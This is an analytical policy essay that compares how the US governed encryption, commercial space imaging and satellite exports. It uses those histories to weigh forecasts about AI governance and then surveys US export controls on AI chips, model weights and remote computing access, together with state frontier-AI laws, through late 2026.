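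The table shows the tiers, with the number of licences in each from NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2023).

| Tier | Who already offers comparable images | What the company must accept | Licences at the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A seller that NOAA does not license, usually a foreign company | Standard conditions, without shutter control | 71 |
| 2 | Only other NOAA licensees | Standard conditions, shutter control and limits on photographing other satellites | 0 |
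| 3 | Nobody | The same as Tier 2, plus any temporary limits that the Pentagon or State Department requires | 19 |

Under this system the government asks whether a restriction would work before it asks how dangerous an image might be. An order to American companies can keep a picture off the market only if every seller holds an American licence. If a French company sells the same picture, buyers can still get it, and the American companies lose customers.

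The rule also sped up decisions. NOAA must presume that an applicant will obey the law unless it has specific, credible evidence to the contrary. It has 60 days to grant or deny a complete application. If it misses that deadline, the applicant can ask for the licence, and NOAA must grant it within three days unless it has such evidence or both sides agree to more time. The FAA's deadline is weaker. Once NOAA has issued a licence, it generally cannot add new conditions.

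The Pentagon kept a good deal of influence over the most advanced satellites. For a Tier 3 system, the secretaries of defense and state decide whether national security or foreign policy requires extra limits. The Commerce Department must accept their judgement on whether limits are needed, but it checks that the limits are lawful and can escalate a disagreement. Each limit lasts at most a year and can be extended twice, for one year each time. After three years it lapses unless one of the two secretaries personally asks for more time. A company can appeal against its tier or its conditions, but not on matters that involve military or foreign affairs functions, which could rule out many of the most important appeals.

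### A satellite that moves through the tiers

Suppose an American company applies to operate a satellite that takes black-and-white images at 0.35 metres, and nobody else yet sells images so sharp. NOAA puts the satellite in Tier 3. The Pentagon wants time to adapt its operations, perhaps by moving equipment under cover when the satellite passes. The company can fly the satellite, but at the Pentagon's request it is temporarily barred from selling images finer than 0.40 metres.

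A second American company then starts selling comparable images. NOAA moves the first satellite to Tier 2, and the ban ends even if it has not expired. The first company must still obey a shutter-control order, which would still work because both sellers hold American licences.

After that, a foreign company catches up, as happened at about this resolution. In the third quarter of 2021, the best foreign black-and-white images on sale had a resolution of 0.40 metres, according to NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2021), and the benchmark for revisiting the same place was about 65 hours. One quarter later, NOAA (2022) put the figures at 0.30 metres and about 24 hours. Two French satellites, Pléiades Neo 3 and 4, had entered service in November and December 2021. An American satellite with a resolution of 0.35 metres would now be in Tier 1, and its owner would no longer be subject to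 shutter control.

NOAA assigns a satellite's tier by comparing everything that makes one image a market substitute for another, not just resolution. A satellite that returns to the same place unusually often can fall into Tier 3 even if its images are ordinary. Breaking Defense reports that officials feared such satellites would reveal troop movements or changes at secret American sites.

A satellite also stays in its tier until NOAA finds that it belongs in a less restricted one, unless the owner asks to change the licence. The American satellite would therefore stay in Tier 1 even if the French company stopped selling its images.

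Few satellites are likely to go through all three tiers. Tier 2 had no licences at the end of 2022, although one informal aim in 2020 had been to place as many licences there as possible, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs Briefing to ACES* (2024). American satellites either had foreign equivalents or had no equal anywhere. That left 19 of 90 licences, about a fifth, subject to shutter control.

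### Did the temporary limits end?

Temporary government controls often become permanent, so the expiry of the first Tier 3 limits in July 2023 was a good test of the new rule. NOAA removed 39 of them, including every temporary limit on the most common type of commercial radar satellite. It also reduced worldwide restrictions on certain kinds of imaging to less than 1% of the Earth's surface. The secretary of defense asked to keep a few limits and must renew that request every year (the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*).

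Umbra, a Californian radar company, was among those that benefited. SpaceNews reported that its licence had stopped it from selling images finer than 25 centimetres, and that it could now offer 16-centimetre images. In August Umbra (2023) published what it called the highest-resolution commercial satellite image ever released. It gained the right to sell its best product because the time limit on the restriction had run out, even though no foreign company had caught up with it.

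Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the remaining limits matter. The government writes them separately for each company, and it did not publish a detailed list of what it had removed, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The average wait for a licence fell from 48 days in 2020 to 14 in 2023, but companies told NOAA that the discussions before an application, which do not count toward the deadline, were opaque and unpredictable in length.

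### Activities that fall between licences

Each agency can license only what its statute covers, and companies keep developing services that no statute covers. HawkEye 360, a Virginia company, operates satellites that locate radio transmitters on the ground. In 2016 NOAA told the company that it did not need an imaging licence, because the law defines remote sensing as collecting data that can be turned into pictures of the Earth's surface, and radio signals can't be used that way. Goehring notes that HawkEye 360 detected the jamming of GPS signals around Ukraine before Russia's 2022 invasion. The government thus had shutter control over some cameras but no equivalent power over HawkEye 360's service, which had obvious military uses.

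The FCC recently faced a similar problem with Reflect Orbital, a company that wants to reflect sunlight onto the Earth from orbit. Objectors worried about its first satellite's effects on astronomy, wildlife and aircraft. The FCC approved the satellite's radio use and said it had no authority over the mirror.

In 2016 the Obama White House proposed a general authorisation process for new kinds of space activity, but Congress did not act on it. The August 2025 executive order told the Commerce Department to develop one.

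### Satellites and the Munitions List

Satellite export controls went through much sharper reversals. According to Hoffner's *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020), the United States put commercial satellites on the Munitions List in 1976. American companies built many of the world's communications satellites, and in the late 1980s they gained permission to launch them on cheap Chinese rockets. After the Tiananmen Square killings, Congress required the president to approve each of these launches as in the national interest.

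In March 1996 President Clinton decided to move commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Control List. Manufacturers wanted easier exports, and Clinton sided with them over the objections of his secretary of state, Warren Christopher. He could do this without Congress, as he did when he moved encryption to the same list later that year.

A month before Clinton's decision, a Chinese rocket carrying the American satellite Intelsat 708 had crashed into a hillside seconds after lift-off. Insurers refused to cover further launches until someone explained the failure. The Chinese launch company set up a review committee that included engineers from Loral, which had built the satellite, and from Hughes, another American manufacturer. No American officials took part. Investigators later alleged that the engineers had helped China diagnose faults in its rockets, and that this help could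 also improve its ballistic missiles. The government fined both companies heavily.

Several people in Congress blamed the looser export rules. But the crash had already happened when the committee met that spring, months before the new rules took effect in the autumn. Hoffner's account makes the blame seem plausible because it mistakenly places the crash after the transfer to Commerce. As Hoffner explains, the violations mostly concerned the rocket, and a licence to export the satellite never covered advice about the rocket. The companies would have needed separate permission for that advice under either department.

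The political reaction was still strong. In October 1998, Congress used the annual defence authorisation act to order all commercial satellites back onto the Munitions List from March 1999. At the time, a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox was still investigating the transfer of technology to China. It finished its classified report in January 1999 and released a public version in May, so the report reinforced the change but could not have caused Congress to vote for it.

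Because Congress made the 1998 change by statute, no president could reverse it by changing a regulation. The Clinton administration had avoided such a statute on encryption by loosening its own rules first. On satellites, Congress wanted tighter controls than the president did and took the decision away from him.

The State Department's rule on foreign products containing American munitions parts now also covered satellites, which gave European manufacturers a reason to avoid those parts. From 2002 the French company Alcatel advertised satellites without them as "ITAR-free", and customers could launch these satellites on Chinese rockets. In a survey led by an Air Force laboratory, American space companies estimated that licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006.

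Industry leaders and officials cited ITAR-free satellites as a main reason for reform. Hoffner doubts the satellites did as much damage as they claimed, partly because American companies' market share recovered while the strict rules were still in force. By 2013 the manufacturer had given up its ITAR-free range, and a State Department investigation found that the most profitable model had contained controlled American parts all along. Hoffner gives more weight to falling military space budgets, which made the government keener to support commercial sales. Both explanations could be partly right, since a threat can persuade lawmakers even after it has faded. Some congressional staff disagreed with Hoffner and called ITAR-free satellites the most compelling case for reform.

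The Obama administration began a general review of export controls in 2009, with strong support from Defense Secretary Robert Gates. It could move many military parts to the Commerce list on its own authority, but it needed Congress to act before it could move satellites. Congress restored the president's power to do so in the defence act for fiscal 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce list in November 2014, after more than 15 years under the stricter rules.

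Congress agreed on condition that the embargo on China stayed. The Commerce Department created a special category for satellites and their parts and kept the ban on selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Commerce usually allows foreign products to contain up to 25% American content without a licence, but this exemption does not cover satellites going to China, so even one American part can block a sale. The 2014 reform made it easier to sell satellites to allies, but the Chinese customers who had wanted ITAR-free satellites still could not buy American ones.

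In October 2024 the Commerce Department removed licence requirements for certain spacecraft and related items going to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, including satellites for imaging and for servicing other satellites. It also eased exports of many spacecraft parts to other allies. At the same time, the Commerce and State Departments proposed exempting some work with foreign space agencies, space tourism and research, and the State Department proposed taking more items off the Munitions List. These further steps were still only proposals in February 2026, according to Mannino and Perry (2026) in *U.S. space export controls*. The licence requirements for China and Russia stayed in place.

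## What does each precedent predict for AI?

Encryption and space companies both ended up in private hands, with export rules still in force. The two precedents differ on points that matter a great deal to an AI developer, including sales to private buyers in China and the need for permission at home.

The table lists predictions about frontier models drawn from each history. The nuclear column is based on the Atomic Energy Act as Congress passed it in 1946, the encryption column on the period from 1977 to 2000, and the space column on the rules for private launches, imaging and satellite exports since 1984. In every row, the prediction from the nuclear monopoly differs from that of encryption, space or both. The last column marks the rows where encryption and space also differ from each other.

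| | Nuclear monopoly | Encryption | Space | Separates encryption from space? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The state owns frontier models and the means of making them | Companies own their models | Companies own their models | No |
| Secrecy of research | The law makes new results secret as soon as they exist | Researchers publish, and officials ask for voluntary review | Officials leave basic research alone but license the sharing of detailed designs with foreigners | Partly |
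| Domestic sale | Only under a federal licence, after a report to Congress | Companies sell models of any strength without asking | Companies sell, but a licence can limit quality or let officials halt sales | Yes |
| Permission before release | The state decides what leaves the laboratory | None at home; a review before export | A compulsory licence, with published standards and a deadline for officials | Yes |
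| Foreign sale | None | Licences at first, then nearly free sale to private buyers in most countries, including China | Licences, which officials ease for allies and refuse for China | Only on China |
| Role of courts | Courts punish people who disclose secrets | Researchers and publishers sue over free speech and win concessions | Companies can appeal refusals, but not most security judgements | Yes |
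| Leverage through purchasing | The state is the only customer, and companies are its contractors | Weak: officials buy the product they prefer and the private market ignores it | Strong: companies depend on government orders | Yes |
| Direction over time | No loosening for about eight years | Controls loosen in steps as private demand grows, and stay loose | Controls loosen where foreign rivals catch up, but Congress may tighten them after a scandal | Yes |

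The two precedents' predictions differ most on whether a company needs the government's permission before releasing a model. The encryption prediction fails if an agency can lawfully stop a company from releasing a model to Americans, and the space prediction fails if a developer can refuse a government review, release the model anyway and face no penalty. A voluntary review supports the encryption prediction if developers really can decline it, as authors could when the NSA reviewed cryptography papers. It supports the space prediction if officials punish developers who decline, perhaps by holding up an export licence, even if the review is officially voluntary.

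A prediction about whether AI controls will tighten or loosen also needs to specify the cause. Encryption took more than two decades to get from the first pressure on researchers to nearly free sale, while the evidence on AI covers only seven years, from 2020 to 2026. If controls only tightened in those years, that would fit the early part of either history. If space is the better guide, we would expect officials to drop a restriction once a foreign company sells something equivalent, while still keeping China out. If encryption is the better guide, we would expect them to loosen controls for nearly everyone once American companies are losing business and Congress threatens to step in. Controls that outlasted both kinds of pressure would count against both precedents.

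### Leung's model of a maturing technology

Some forecasters made their predictions before Washington acted, so they did not have the benefit of hindsight. The most systematic forecast is Leung's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* It covers what Leung calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have a wide range of uses, great economic value and a substantial effect on national security.

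Leung's model has three actors. The state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from the technology's risks. Firms want profit, and researchers want to pursue their research. These goals stay the same, but money and expertise move between the actors as the technology passes through three stages:

- **Emergence and promise.** Academics and government laboratories do the early research, mostly with public money, because private investors find it too uncertain.
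- **Commercialisation and proliferation.** Companies start selling products, and private funding overtakes public funding. Other countries build up their own industries. The state becomes a customer for technology it no longer leads, and starts to worry about what adversaries could do with it.
- **Consolidation and contestation.** A few firms come to dominate the market, and their conflict with the state sharpens. Often a conspicuous accident or misuse alarms the public and gives officials the momentum to regulate.

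In Leung's model, as a technology matures, the state depends more on firms for the best products and also tries harder to stop them from spreading those products abroad. A government that seeks AI companies as suppliers while restricting their exports is behaving much as the model predicts.

Leung tested the model on aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. The model describes seven relationships between pairs of actors. Cryptography fitted six of them and aerospace four. These results are weaker support for the model because Leung had also used the case studies to refine it. AI policy after 2019 is a more independent test.

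Aerospace fitted badly because nearly all its firms rely on government contracts. Even newer ones such as SpaceX compete for NASA's business. Cryptography firms, by contrast, get only a small share of their revenue from the government. Leung concluded that the government gets its way more often in industries that depend on its contracts. If that is right, an AI company with hundreds of millions of private users should be able to resist official pressure better than a satellite company can.

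In 2019 Leung placed AI in the second stage, and made three forecasts that went against common opinion at the time.

The first prediction was that the government would use export controls to keep AI technology, knowledge and talent from American adversaries. In November 2018 the Commerce Department had announced that it was considering controls on "emerging technologies", and AI had the longest entry on its list. Leung expected such controls to work poorly on software, as they had with cryptography, and to anger companies and scientists.

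Leung's second forecast was that AI firms would split over military work. A few prominent firms might refuse it, but others, especially traditional contractors and firms the public rarely notices, would willingly sell. Many people had taken a 2018 dispute at Google as a sign that Silicon Valley would refuse defence work. More than 4,000 Google employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract.

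Finally, Leung predicted that AI researchers would lose influence. Companies would control more research funding, and the government would restrict researchers through visas, deemed-export rules and perhaps prepublication review. Leung noted that Amazon and Microsoft had kept government contracts despite protests from their staff.

The export-control forecast identified a specific tool, but the model is of little help in predicting who wins once a conflict begins. Leung's third stage for cryptography, "contestation", starts in 1991 and has not ended. It includes both the Clipper chip and the January 2000 rule that freed most sales, so the term fits both a government that tightens control and one that gives up. The forecast about researchers had weaker historical support, since Leung found that the law had not substantially constrained cryptographers. Leung also rated microprocessors "low"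 for security relevance, but within a few years advanced chips had become a main target of American export controls.

Leung called the forecasts conservative by design. They extend old patterns, so they cannot account for exceptional events. Leung lists a few that could break the pattern, including AI firms becoming so rich that the state cannot constrain them, and a rivalry with China so intense that the state organises the whole industry.

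### A state project or "soft nationalization"

Two years before Leung, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan also studied earlier technologies (nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology) in the Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017). They recommended that AI policy preserve American technological leadership, support peaceful and commercial use, and reduce the risk of catastrophe. These recommendations are hard to turn into a forecast, because the goals conflict when a profitable American export is also dangerous, and the list doesn't show which goal officials will put first.

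Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm, made a much bolder forecast in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his online essay Situational Awareness, he argued that the national security agencies would step in once AI came close to matching people at most mental work, a level often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. He wrote that, one way or another, the American government "will be at the helm", and that the leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). In a summary published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

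This forecast is the closest to the nuclear column. Events up to the end of 2026 can make it look more or less likely but cannot refute it, because its date will not have arrived. The phrase "some form of" is also broad, since a modest federal laboratory working alongside private companies might qualify. A merger of the leading laboratories under government direction is the better test, because it would clearly differ from the ordinary relationship between a state and its suppliers.

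In response, other forecasters proposed a model the same year that they called "soft nationalization". They argued that the government cares about controlling certain uses of frontier AI, which it can do without owning the companies. Buying out firms worth more than a trillion dollars each would be very difficult, both legally and financially. Officials could get most of what they wanted through rules on who the customers are, what staff may disclose, how companies guard their models and which uses they may offer. The forecasters listed thirteen groups of such tools and expected officials to add more of them as security worries grew, and to take over the industry only as a last resort.

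One objection to this model is that if officials were frightened enough of AI, legal and financial obstacles would matter much less, and government lawyers would find ways around the legal ones. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is thus largely about how frightened officials will become, and how soon. The histories of encryption and space do little to settle that.

Soft nationalization implies that controls increase as AI improves, so a long period of loosening while models became more powerful would count heavily against it. Its predictions about which tools the government will use are much harder to disprove, because it lists thirteen groups of tools and almost any new rule for AI companies would seem to confirm it.

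### Comparing traits instead of histories

Vermeer took a different approach in 2024 and scored technologies on traits that affect how well governments can control them.

| Technology | Is it dangerous? | Does it have both civilian and military uses? | Is it hard for newcomers to compete? | Are there physical assets that officials can control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
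| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The last column explains much of Vermeer's warning against copying encryption policy. Officials tried to control algorithms and software, which people could copy and publish. Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any scheme that depends mainly on controlling such things, including model weights.

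Vermeer gives two further reasons. First, encryption policy set national security against the economy, although a strong American software industry is itself part of national security. Second, the policy lost the consent it had depended on. The NSA's talks with academics around 1980 had produced some agreement on what the agency could fairly ask for, but that agreement eroded over the following decades, partly because companies felt that officials had shut them out of decisions.

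Vermeer did not score space on the four traits, but rockets would get a "yes" on all of them, as nuclear technology does. Yet the United States took ownership of bomb material and only licensed private rockets. So although the traits may show which controls could work, they don't determine which ones a government will choose.

They do suggest that different parts of AI could follow different precedents. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which are expensive physical objects from a few suppliers. That resembles the nuclear column of Vermeer's table. Published weights resemble encryption software, because there is no physical object for officials to guard. On this reasoning, controls on chips should last longer than controls on open-weight models, and treating both alike would go against the table's logic.

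### Chosen with hindsight?

Anyone comparing precedents in 2026 already knows that the US government has used export rules and pre-release reviews for AI, so they could easily pick two histories that contain both and then claim that they fit.

Leung's thesis partly answers this objection, because encryption and space come from a list that Leung drew up by stated criteria well before the events of 2026. Leung rated seven technologies for economic value, security relevance and generality, and kept the three with the highest overall scores. Cryptography scored "high" on all three criteria, while aerospace scored "high" on the first two and "moderate" on generality. Nuclear technology was dropped because it scored "low" on generality, since it has a few enormously important uses, whereas AI has a great many.

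This is only a partial answer. The table of predictions has no column for biotechnology, which also scored "high" on all three traits, ahead of aerospace. A biotechnology column might have predicted better than encryption or commercial space. The choice of rows may also reflect hindsight, because someone who didn't know about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic might not have included purchasing. The table's descriptions of the past are more reliable, since those histories were largely settled before 2020.

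The other main objection is that both precedents can fit almost any outcome, because the government both tightened and loosened controls in each. An advocate of the space precedent can point to the 1998 satellite law if AI controls tighten, and to the 2014 reform if they loosen.

A little probability shows why this matters. An observation favours encryption over space by the ratio

P(observation | encryption) ÷ P(observation | space)

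where each term is the chance that the precedent gave to the observation in advance. Suppose that someone reasoning from encryption gives a 90% chance that developers will need no permission to release models at home, and someone reasoning from space gives it 10%. If developers turn out to need none, the ratio is 9, which is strong evidence for encryption. Now suppose that both say only that controls could go either way, and give each outcome 50%. The ratio is 1 whatever happens, so they have learned nothing about which precedent is better.

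Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they rarely focus on the same part of it. Some cover the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945. Others draw on the failed postwar plan for international control of atomic energy, the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, arms treaties, or safety rules for power stations. Early studies mostly used the 1940s, while more recent ones have turned to later treaties and regulation. Hatz suggests that this shift reflects the speed of AI's development, and that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

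Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful as a source of concepts such as deterrence, as a warning about policies that would fail, and as a way to make radical proposals easier to discuss. These uses don't require AI to resemble nuclear technology closely, but they also don't predict what a government will do. Someone looking for ideas can reasonably borrow from whichever decade is most helpful, but a forecast made that way could never be proved wrong.

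### The scoring rule

The remedy is to hold each precedent to the cells in the table of predictions. On every row, a precedent gets 1 point if its cell matches what the government did to companies, loses 1 if the government did the opposite, and gets 0 if the evidence is mixed or has not arrived. Four conditions go with this:

- Nobody may move to a different period of history after seeing the result. The nuclear column stays at 1946, even though a later date would often fit better.
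- When comparing two precedents, only rows on which their cells differ count. Private ownership of frontier models therefore counts against the nuclear monopoly but does nothing to separate encryption from space.
- Speeches, stated intentions and official labels score nothing. What counts is a legal act, or a penalty that a company suffered.
- On direction over time, a precedent scores only if the cause matches as well. Loosening because foreign rivals caught up and loosening because a court ruled against the government are different results.

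The licence requirement in the June 2026 letter to Anthropic fits both precedents, because encryption and satellites both spent years under export licences. On licensing, the two precedents differ only over China. The encryption precedent predicts that officials will eventually let private Chinese buyers use American frontier models, while the space precedent predicts that they will free access for allies but keep China out.

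All three precedents can also lose points on the same row, which would suggest that the government is treating AI in a new way. A lead of one or two points is not convincing, because the rows are not independent. For instance, a government that requires a licence before release has usually restricted domestic sale as well, so one decision can change the scores on two rows.

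## What rules did the United States place on AI chips, models and developers from 2020 on?

Leung's forecast of export controls on AI soon came true, though on a small scale. On January 6, 2020, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export one kind of AI software, which trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images. It later extended the controls to chips, then to model weights, and in November 2026 to foreign data centres that rent out computing power. Developers faced fewer rules, most of which came from the states.

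### Software that reads satellite images

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) controlled exports of a program only if it let a user mark objects such as vehicles or houses in an image, evened out differences of scale, colour and rotation between the marked samples, trained a neural network on them, and used that network to find similar objects elsewhere. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, unless the shipment was the US government's own. The rule did not restrict sales within the United States.

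The legal basis for the control was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also underlies the later rules on chips and weights. Officials put the software in a temporary category for items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. Entries in this category lapse after a year unless officials extend them. Officials planned to use that time to ask other countries to adopt the same control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) extended the entry in January 2022, and a later bureau table listed January 6, 2023 as its expiry date. NOAA's temporary limits on imaging satellites, introduced in the same year as the software control, had a similar default end date.

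### Chips for China

The far more important controls of October 7, 2022 required licences to send China advanced chips, computers containing them, and much of the equipment for making them. Officials had looked for points in the supply chain where the United States and its allies were well ahead. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) lists four: the chips, the machines that make them, the parts for those machines, and design software. The government's main stated worry was that China would use AI to modernise its military and carry out surveillance.

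Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule covering only exports from the United States would have missed them. The Commerce Department also claimed authority over chips made abroad with American technology or software, under what is called a foreign direct product rule. This rule bases American jurisdiction on how a product was made, whereas the State Department's satellite rule based it on what the product contained.

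The 2022 rule covered chips based on both their computing speed and how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by making the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the controls so that a slow connection no longer exempted a chip. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, with much lower computing speed.

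In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the Commerce Department's control over foreign-made goods and changed its list of restricted foreign organisations. In January 2025, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required factories that make chips to other companies' designs to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled unless they could show otherwise.

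Officials had loosened the limits on encryption step by step, but each revision of the chip rules from 2022 to January 2025 closed a gap that the previous one had left.

### A duty to report large training runs

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which imposed the first federal duty specifically on frontier developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. Companies training or planning to train a very large model had to tell the Commerce Department, describe how they protected the model's weights, and report the results of their safety tests.

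For most models the duty began above 10²⁶ computational operations, the total number of calculations in training. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's best chips of 2023. Reaching the threshold takes

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 290 days

With 100,000 such chips it takes about a month. The threshold was therefore high for 2023 but within reach soon afterwards.

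The order required developers to report information but not to get permission, so a developer could report alarming test results and still release the model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty after less than 15 months.

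### The 2025 weights rule

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time. Officials argued that advanced models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support powerful cyberattacks. They worried about weights even more than chips because anyone with a copy can send it anywhere instantly.

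The rule sorted countries into three groups. The first was the United States and 18 close allies, the third was China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes, and the second was everyone else, including Israel, Singapore and several NATO members. Allies could buy chips almost without limit. Each country in the middle group had a quota for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the quota came to

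790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

Companies could get more chips through special authorisations for data centres. An American company that used the broadest authorisation had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in the export regulations for telling companies where to keep their computing power.

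The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, whatever the destination. American developers would seldom have had to apply, because a company based in the United States or an allied country could send its weights anywhere outside the embargoed group without a licence if the receiving data centre met the government's security standards. For exports that still needed a licence, officials would presume approval for allies and denial for everyone else. The department also claimed authority over closed weights that foreign developers had trained on controlled chips, but Gibson Dunn doubted it could enforce this.

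Weights that a developer had published for anyone to download were exempt, because the export regulations do not cover published software and technology. Publication also affected closed models. As the National Law Review explained, the rule did not cover any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. The working threshold was therefore

T = max(10²⁶, C)

where C is the number of operations that went into the most advanced open-weight model. If somebody published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models below that level would also be free of control. A company could take an open model and train it further in private, too, as long as the extra training stayed under 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of C, whichever was higher.

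This resembles NOAA's tiers for imaging satellites. The weights rule went further in one respect, because a published model could release American competitors from control whether its developer was American or foreign.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Industry and some partner countries objected. In April seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to withdraw the rule, arguing that it burdened American companies and would drive other countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The text stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when the department deleted the entry for weights, the country quotas and the definition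 of "model weights" (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*).

### Chip sales for a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which stopped the sales. In July the administration decided to allow them. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips in China, in return for the licences.

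Lawyers immediately questioned whether the deal was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control act forbids fees for licence applications. A company that cannot sell without a licence has little choice about the terms, which weakens any defence that the companies agreed to pay.

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for 25%. The licensing side of this became the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026. For chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a limit on memory speed, officials would now consider applications to sell to China case by case, where before they had presumed denial. The conditions were strict:

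- Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales could not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that American customers needed.
- The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users.
- An independent American laboratory had to test samples in the United States before export.

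The new policy applied only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan had to enter the country first. On January 14, Trump had imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under a trade law about imports that threaten national security. This let the government collect its share as an import duty rather than as a tax on exports, which the Constitution bans.

In the encryption and space histories, officials sometimes gave way to companies that wanted to sell abroad, but they didn't take a percentage of the sales. The January rule only partly fits the prediction about China based on the space precedent, because officials withheld Nvidia's newest chips but agreed to consider sales of a chip at least as powerful as the ones they had blocked in 2022.

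### Chip rules at the end of 2026

The Commerce Department did not enforce the diffusion rule, which left a gap for Chinese companies that bought chips outside China. About a year later, it issued guidance saying that it would enforce licence requirements on companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips Chinese companies had bought through the gap in the meantime. Data centres that already had the chips could keep using them.

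Chinese companies could also rent chips that they could not buy. In 2009 the department had advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014. The interim rule of November 19, 2026 narrows that position, as Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It works through the hardware. A company now needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. That is

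12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200 chips

or less than a tenth of the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit covers linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several connected sites. Operators that already served such customers above the limit had 90 days to get a licence.

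The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials feared that buyers there would pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Unusually, the Commerce Department's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

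Controls on computing power for China have expanded since October 2022, though "in fits and starts", as Morrison Foerster puts it. The January 2026 decision on the H200 was one of the interruptions. Gayed, who writes for investors, calls the November rule one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy. That is hard to accept, because the quotas it removed had never bound anyone, while its new licence requirements took effect on the day of publication.

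Members of Congress have mostly wanted tighter chip controls than the president has. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the Commerce Department explicit power over rented computing. That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee also approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China much as it can block arms sales. If Congress enacted the second bill, it would take part of the decision away from the president, as it did with satellites in 1998.

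### State laws on frontier developers

After Trump revoked Biden's order, the states wrote most of the general rules for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish plans for managing severe risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the news site The Paypers. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises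 the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

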